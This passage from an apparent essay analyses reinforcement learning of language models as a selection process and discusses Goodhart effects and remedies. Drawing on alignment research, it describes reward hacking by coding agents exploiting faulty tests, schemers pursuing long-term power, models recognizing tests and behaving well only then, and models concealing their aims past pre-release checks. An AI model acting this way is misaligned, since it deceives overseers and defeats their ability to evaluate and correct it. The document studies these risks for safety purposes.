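The *natural* policy gradient measures the size of a step by how far it moves the probabilities, not the logits. This removes the extra factor of probability from the change in each logit, so A grows at the rate p(1 − p), as in the replicator equation. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) describes the same link for any number of types. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) uses this link to design a training method that adapts faster than the ordinary gradient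 when rewards change.

The table shows how long A takes to reach a probability of 50 per cent.

| Starting probability of A | Natural policy gradient | Ordinary policy gradient | Training on A as a given answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 | 4.0 |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so the useful comparison is how the figures grow down each column. Under the ordinary policy gradient, an answer that starts ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as long to become common.

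In practice, the model learns from sampled answers. When a rare A appears, the ordinary gradient gives its logit almost a full push, but at a probability of 1 per cent, A appears only about once in 100 samples. Matching the replicator equation would require dividing each push by the answer's probability, which makes it 100 times as large here. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction makes the updates noisier. GRPO makes part of the correction by dividing rewards by their spread within each group of sampled answers, which multiplies the push by about ten at a 1 per cent success rate.

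Training on a given answer, A, works in the opposite way, because the push on A's logit is 1 − p, which is strongest when A is rare. The model also doesn't have to produce A first, so this training can teach it an answer that it would not have given in a trillion attempts.

The ordinary gradient also favours common answers over rarer ones that are just as good, which makes the model's answers less varied. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that if two options earn the same top reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 20 and 10 per cent and a wrong answer has 70. When the wrong answer has fallen to 1 per cent, the correct ones are at 66 and 33 per cent under the replicator equation, but at about 92.5 and 6.5 per cent under the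 ordinary gradient.

### When unscored behavior spreads

These calculations give every answer its own logit. In a real network, outputs share parameters, so rewarding one output also changes the probability of others that nobody has sampled or scored.

Barzdukas and colleagues showed this by teaching a small language model to play two characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly if they were labeled A and refused to answer if they were labeled B. Bob did the reverse. At first, the model chose each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labeled A. The model came to choose Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labeled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on those labeled B, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

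Nobody had rewarded the model for refusing the B questions, but the refusals spread because they belonged to a character that did well on A. This is a correlated response, like the one that may have made hens selected for their eggs more aggressive. Final accuracy on A was close to the 65 per cent the model had scored before it learned either character, which suggests that training mostly changed which character the model played. The researchers built the two characters on purpose, so we can't tell from the experiment how often reinforcement learning works this way in ordinary models.

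### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If policy-gradient training is selection, it needs variation to work on. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that when a problem is too hard, every answer sampled in GRPO fails and earns 0. The group's average is then also 0, so GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages any of the answers, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

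To get around this, they had models attempt each problem up to 256 times. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten it never solved. The model first learned from a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This fits the idea that worked solutions introduce new variants and rewards make the successful ones common.

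*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's individual word choices contribute to the improvement from reinforcement learning. Training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent, measured on 120 problems from a difficult mathematics competition. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred next word, or piece of a word, wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35 per cent alone.

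So the original model could already write most of a successful solution, although a few decisive choices may be the hard part of a problem. The substitution method also kept more variety. In 256 attempts it solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model. One would expect this loss of variety if training concentrates probability on answers that were already common.

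One of their tests made the original model favour its own most probable answers more strongly, which brought no consistent gain on the competition problems. This is weak evidence against selection, because the test selected answers by how likely the model found them, while reinforcement learning selected them by whether they were correct. Picking out a correct answer whenever the original model produced one in 16 attempts would have solved 30 per cent of the problems, well above the trained model's result on one attempt, though the trained model solved 40 per cent when it also had 16.

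Zhang and colleagues cite work by Yue and colleagues, who found that original models catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts. The evidence so far suggests that standard reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely. But counting solved problems is an imprecise way to tell old abilities from new ones. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem will fail all of 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time, so a newly solved problem may be one the model could occasionally solve before training.

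Whether training adds something new or only reweights what is already there also depends on whether we look at single steps or whole solutions. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 20 per cent of the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in 10 million attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the model will solve the hard problem about 35 per cent of the time. Selection has only reweighted steps the model could already take, but the complete solution is new for practical purposes. Repeated selection takes a population outside its original range in this way. Cai and colleagues cite research in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what models could solve.

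### Which kinds of training are selection?

| Method | Selection among outputs? | Selection among models? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on given answers | No, the examples decide what becomes common | No |
| Policy-gradient training | Yes, repeated, with spillover to unsampled outputs | No |
| Best-of-n sampling | Yes, one-step | No |
| Evolution strategies | Only through the models that produce them | Yes, but the copies merge into one model each round |
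| Choosing which finished version to release | No | Yes, one-step |

The link between gradient descent and evolution is a mathematical fact about small steps when a model is trained on given answers. It adds no predictions, because anyone who can calculate the gradient already knows where the next step will go. Speciation, competition between lineages and sudden jumps in ability all depend on features that are not in the proofs.

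One testable prediction of the replicator equation is that, in policy-gradient training, the average reward should rise at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards. Otwinowski and LaMont cite this as a classic result about fitness. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a model solves a problem with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the model should learn fastest from problems it solves about half the time and learn nothing from those it always or never solves.

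A second prediction is that, if training follows the replicator equation, the average target changes at a rate equal to the covariance of reward and target among the model's current outputs. The average target therefore starts to fall when that covariance turns negative, even if the model knows nothing about how it is scored. If errors in the reward are independent of the target, the covariance can't be negative, so the earlier proof about one round of selection also applies to each small step of training.

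The ordinary gradient is less safe because it weights each output by the square of its probability. Suppose half of a model's answers are one stock reply that the reward overrates, and the other half are thousands of different answers that the reward ranks accurately. Training can then lower the average target even when the overall covariance is positive, because the stock reply gets almost all the weight. Shared parameters add changes that neither formula includes.

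A developer could test the prediction by having people rate a sample of outputs at intervals during training. If the selection account is roughly right, the covariance between those ratings and the reward should shrink towards zero before the average rating starts to fall.

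## Which institutional process most resembles gradient training?

A company scores its salespeople by how many calls they make. The calls get shorter, and sales fall. John and colleagues use this as an example of gaming, in which staff hang up early on purpose even though longer calls would more often end in a sale. But the company could get the same result in three other ways.

- *One-step filtering*: The company hires the applicants who made the most calls in their last job, and they happen to be people who keep calls short.
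- *Repeated selection with inheritance*: The people with the highest counts train the new recruits, who pick up their brisk manner. The best of those recruits train the next group.
- *Deliberate gaming*: A salesperson works out that short calls raise the count and starts hanging up early.
- *Habit*: A manager praises people after days with many calls. Those are mostly days of short calls, so over the months a salesperson's calls get shorter, without the salesperson planning it or even noticing.

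In the last case the salesperson has changed, but nobody set out to raise the count, so the process is neither selection among salespeople nor gaming. The table compares the four processes with policy-gradient training, which makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely.

| Process | Must anyone aim at the score? | Does the unit change? | Where variants come from | Feedback | Do changes accumulate? |
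|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step filtering | No | No | The existing pool | One decision per unit | No |
| Repeated selection with inheritance | No | No, but its successors differ | Copying with small errors | One outcome per lifetime | Yes, over generations |
| Deliberate gaming | Yes | Yes | Someone thinks of them | None needed once the rule is known | Yes |
| Habit | No | Yes | The person's own varying behavior | After many separate acts | Yes |
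| Policy-gradient training | No | Yes | The model's own varying outputs | A score for each sampled output | Yes |

Habit matches training on all five features, repeated selection and gaming on two each, and filtering on one. These totals are crude because they weight every feature equally. The feature in the first column matters most for predicting Goodhart effects, because it determines whether the damage occurs only once someone is clever enough to cause it. Only gaming differs from training on that feature.

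Best-of-n sampling is one-step filtering. Training on given answers fits none of the four and is more like an apprentice copying a master's work.

Even the closest match resembles gradient training only loosely. A salesperson who gets one verdict from a manager every working day would need about 4,000 years to collect a million of them, while a training run can score a million answers. The manager's praise can also shape the salesperson only so far, because the salesperson has friends, other ambitions and a life outside the company.

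### Are habits a kind of selection?

Habit formation is selection if the units are actions, because actions that succeeded become more frequent. The laboratory head described earlier, who repeated whatever had last led to a publication, is an example. John and colleagues take this idea from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who called it "selection by consequences" in 1981, and they base their single theory of incentives and selection partly on it.

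The main example of a habit that goes wrong is addiction. The brain cannot calculate how much each action will contribute to a person's wellbeing, so it relies on proxies, including bursts of dopamine. These bursts strengthen the connections behind whatever the person was doing. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain overvalues actions that lead to the drug, and other activities lose value by comparison. The competitors here are patterns of connections in the brain, which cannot game a measure. Training a neural network on a faulty reward works in much the same way, since it strengthens whatever produced the reward.

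In a commentary published with the article, Bartlett objected to equating a person's intentional choice of actions with the unintentional selection of traits. John and colleagues replied that they meant only that the two work alike, which is enough to explain why proxies fail in both.

Bartlett's distinction still matters when foresight would change the outcome. In one of the simulated scientific fields, careful methods survived because small cuts in effort brought no advantage, even though giving up all care would have brought one. A researcher who understood this could have switched straight to the worst method.

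Policy-gradient training by itself has no such foresight, because it can reinforce only what the model happens to produce. But a model that can reason about consequences may produce the distant option on purpose, and training will then reinforce it.

Another commentator, Moldoveanu, attributes proxy failure to the people under evaluation being more sophisticated than their evaluators. They usually see more of the task, spend more time on it and think harder about it. John and colleagues answer that proxies also fail when the units are completely passive. They are right that sophistication isn't necessary, but it gives a unit more ways to raise its score. Moldoveanu's explanation will therefore apply to more cases as models become more capable than the systems that grade them.

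### Selection among motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies selection to *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside a model that influence its behavior. One pattern might make a robot reach for trash whenever it sees some. A pattern has influence to the extent that the model would act differently without it, and training selects the pattern if it increases that influence.

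Some patterns are *motivations*, which make the model more likely to take actions that it predicts will lead to a particular result. Describing them this way helps predict behaviour, but doesn't imply that the network contains a separate part that wants things.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram to work out which motivations training will favour. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a rating from a reward model. The reward determines which patterns gain influence. One can then place any motivation on the diagram and ask how far pursuing it would lead training to select it.

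An agent that cares only about passing correct tests does well, but it gets less reward than one that also satisfies faulty tests and produces what the reward model scores highly. Another agent might seek a high number in the log file where the system records rewards. Editing the file doesn't change the reward used in training, so training doesn't strengthen that motivation. If the agent can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the reward used in training, so training strengthens the motivation.

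Three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward in this setting:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim at reward itself, or at something else that closely determines whether they gain influence.
- *Schemers* have some later goal, such as long-term power, and seek reward because they must be selected to reach it.
- *Kludges* are patchworks of narrower motivations and routines that together earn as much as the other two.

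A fitness-seeker or schemer is strategic in the way gaming requires, but a kludge need not be, and it resembles the salesperson's habit. All three can behave identically in training, so we can't tell which kind a model is by counting how often it exploits its tests.

The prediction also depends on factors other than selection. Models start from patterns learned by imitating text, and Mallen and Shlegeris think many finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the tricks that would have been rewarded. A great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, so training is more likely to produce one of them. But narrow routines are faster than reasoning about how to get selected, which favours kludges.

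Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a case that their model handles badly. Early in training, developers might catch an AI using a trick clumsily and penalize it a few times, after which it never tries the trick again, even though a subtler version would have been rewarded. People's habits can depend on their history in the same way. A population of laboratories is more likely to find the subtler version, because penalizing one laboratory doesn't stop the others from trying it. This is another reason to compare training with habit rather than with selection among many units.

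One reader commented that the model leaves out reflection, which may become a main influence on the motivations of more capable systems. The model may also miss selection after training. If every copy of an AI system can read from and write to a shared memory, notes that lead to more notes like themselves will spread. That would resemble students inheriting their supervisors' methods more closely than anything in gradient training does.

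### When training produces a strategist

Hiring by test scores can bring in someone who was already a cheat, whereas training can turn a model that didn't pursue its score into one that does. The model then behaves strategically even though the training process has no intentions.

Recent models provide some evidence of both habit and strategy. Mallen and Shlegeris cite work at Anthropic on a model that exploited its rewards when coding but behaved as intended in conversation. One would expect this split from a kludge, since a model that sought reward everywhere would have less reason to change with the setting. Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, has occasionally schemed, which is strategic behavior, but its aim was to protect animal welfare in some situations and to remain harmless in others, not to get a high score.

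They also suspect that training made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat better at recognizing when it was being tested. Developers who keep finding bad behavior may end up training the model on something very close to their own tests. A model can satisfy that training by behaving well everywhere, or by noticing when it is being tested and behaving well only then.

A researcher can tell habit from strategy only by putting the model in a situation where the two lead to different actions. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an *honest test*, developers credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that seeks reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove this tendency. A model that seeks influence after training should refuse, to avoid detection. A model with only a narrow habit of exploiting faulty code tests may have no particular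 response, because the offer doesn't resemble the situations that formed the habit.

Varied training tasks could favour a general reward-seeking pattern over a patchwork of habits. Suppose that the habits score 0.9 on familiar tasks and 0.5 on new ones, while the general pattern scores 0.9 on both. The general pattern's average advantage is only 0.008 if 2 per cent of tasks are new, but 0.2 if half are. Under the replicator equation, a general pattern that starts with 1 per cent of the influence needs about 570 units of time to reach half in the first case and 23 in the second. This calculation simplifies by treating each pattern as a separate type, although patterns in a network share parameters. Mallen and Shlegeris make the same argument without the numbers, but add that developers may use so few kinds of reward that habits are enough.

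Developers also filter models after training, by testing them and deciding which to release. Suppose that of 100 possible models, 80 exploit tests out of habit, 18 behave as intended, and 2 conceal their aims well. If the developers' checks catch 90 per cent of the first group and none of the others, 28 models pass. The share that behave as intended rises from 18 to 64 per cent, so the filter is well worth having, but the share that conceal their aims also rises, from 2 to 7 per cent.

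If developers then reuse and adjust whichever training recipe passed, this is repeated selection with inheritance among recipes. Institutions and AI development can both combine several of the four processes. A university shapes its researchers' habits and then decides whom to promote, just as a laboratory trains a model and then decides whether to release it.

### Is training more like selective breeding?

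A common argument for pessimism about training compares it to natural selection, which favoured reproduction for billions of years and still produced people who use contraception. If that comparison is right, we should not expect a trained model to share the goal behind its training.

Selective breeding is arguably a better comparison, because breeders choose which traits to reward and what conditions the animals live in, much as developers choose the training text, the tasks and the rewards. People bred dogs to live with them, and most breeds do so safely, though dogs have no general drive to produce as many descendants as possible. On this view, a model should be judged by how it behaves in conditions like those it was trained in, and its failure to pursue reward in every possible situation is no more alarming than a dog's failure to maximize its number of offspring.

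Training also gives developers advantages that breeders lack. A breeder judges whole animals and has to wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient descent can adjust every parameter after each batch of examples. Unlike a genome, which can't encode an idea such as what people want from a companion, a language model can represent what its developers want in detail, although that doesn't guarantee that the idea will guide its behavior.

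The comparison is good, but it supports less optimism than it seems to. Breeders had complete control over the score when they selected hens for laying in single cages, and those hens died in large numbers when housed together. Being able to set the criterion doesn't make it easy to choose the right one. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that rewarding only the intended behavior will become harder as companies train models on more difficult tasks.

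Breeding also leaves each animal's genes unchanged, while gradient training repeatedly alters a single model. Human learning is closer in this respect, since the brain adjusts its connections throughout life. But people can't freely choose what their brains find rewarding, and insulting someone or telling a lie can feel good. Gradient training combines the fine adjustments of learning with a criterion that someone chooses, as in breeding. Training a dog's habits by rewarding individual actions also combines the two, so it resembles gradient training more closely than breeding does.

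### What the comparison predicts about remedies

If a Goodhart effect comes from selection or habit, appeals to honesty should do little, because nobody is being dishonest. Such appeals can reduce gaming. John and colleagues mention an experiment, described by the commentator Fernández-Dols, in which participants gamed instructions they saw as arbitrarily imposed. The gaming disappeared when the instructions were clear and the procedure was fair.

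Psychologists who misunderstand statistical power are in a different position. They believe their methods are sound, so they need to learn statistics. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a similar possibility in training. A model may get a low reward for refusing to write a fixed answer into its program to pass a faulty test. Training might then make it want to write such answers, or make it believe that its developers want them. In the second case, the model would stop once the developers convinced it that they don't.

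An appeal to honesty could even do harm if the reward contradicts it. If developers tell a model not to exploit faulty tests but reward it when it does, training strengthens disobedience as well as the exploitation. *Inoculation prompting* avoids this by changing the training instructions to match the rewarded behaviour. A model that exploits a test with permission is still following instructions, so its tendency to follow them is more likely to survive.

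Unlike hens, language models respond to instructions, so an appeal can reduce how often the model tries a trick. How much this helps depends on the form of training. If an appeal makes a trick 100 times rarer, cutting it from 1 answer in 100 to 1 in 10,000, then in the earlier two-answer model the time the trick takes to reach half of all answers rises from 54 units to about 5,000 under the ordinary policy gradient. Under the replicator equation it only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2. An appeal may therefore do more in training than in the simulated laboratories, but it works by making the trick rarer among the answers available to selection, and training still rewards the trick when it appears.

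Changing the criterion removes that reward. If 5 per cent of a coding agent's tests are faulty, a pattern that exploits them might score 1.00 while one that doesn't scores 0.95. Under the replicator equation, the exploiting pattern takes about 92 units of time to grow from 1 per cent of the influence to half. Repairing four fifths of the faulty tests increases this to about 460.

The clearest similarity between institutions and training is that correcting the measure helps in both. Hens survived far better when breeders selected whole cages, and dairy cows' fertility stopped declining after breeders added it to their selection index. Penalizing the habits that a reward model had scored too highly let researchers train a language model for longer and get better results.

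John and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Kurth-Nelson and colleagues to use several proxies and keep reviewing them. They point out that any system that ranks consistently is in effect using one combined score, which can fail like any other. A system could avoid this by changing its proxy periodically, keeping each one long enough for units to improve on it but not long enough for them to exploit it. This remedy applies to both selection and gaming, so its success would not show which had caused the problem.

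Randomizing does not separate the causes well either, because it weakens both. If a coin toss replaced the coding agent's reward half of the time, the exploiting pattern would have half the advantage and take twice as long to reach half of the influence. The model would also learn everything useful more slowly. Similarly, a person would have less reason to game a score if luck decided half of the outcomes. In the simulations of science, funding by lottery slowed the decline without stopping it.

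The effect of stopping earlier is more useful for telling gradual selection from deliberate exploitation. Halfway to the 92 units, the exploiting pattern still has only 9 per cent of the influence, so a developer who stops there avoids most of the harm. Stopping early prevents much less harm when someone already knows about the faulty tests, because that person can exploit them on the first day. Experiments with reward models fit the gradual account, since the target usually rises before it falls. Institutions provide little comparable evidence because they rarely stop using a score while it still seems to work.

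The clearest difference between gaming and selection is that hiding the criterion makes gaming harder but has no effect on selection. The commentator Haig argues that students can exploit objective criteria more easily than subjective ones, and that people may strive harder when they don't know how others will judge their work. Selection worked on the hens even though they never knew what the breeders were counting. To distinguish strategy from habit in a model, a developer could train two copies on the same tasks and rewards, and describe the grader to only one of them. If the informed copy learned to exploit the grader much sooner, that would be evidence of strategy. If both learned equally quickly, habit would be the simpler explanation.
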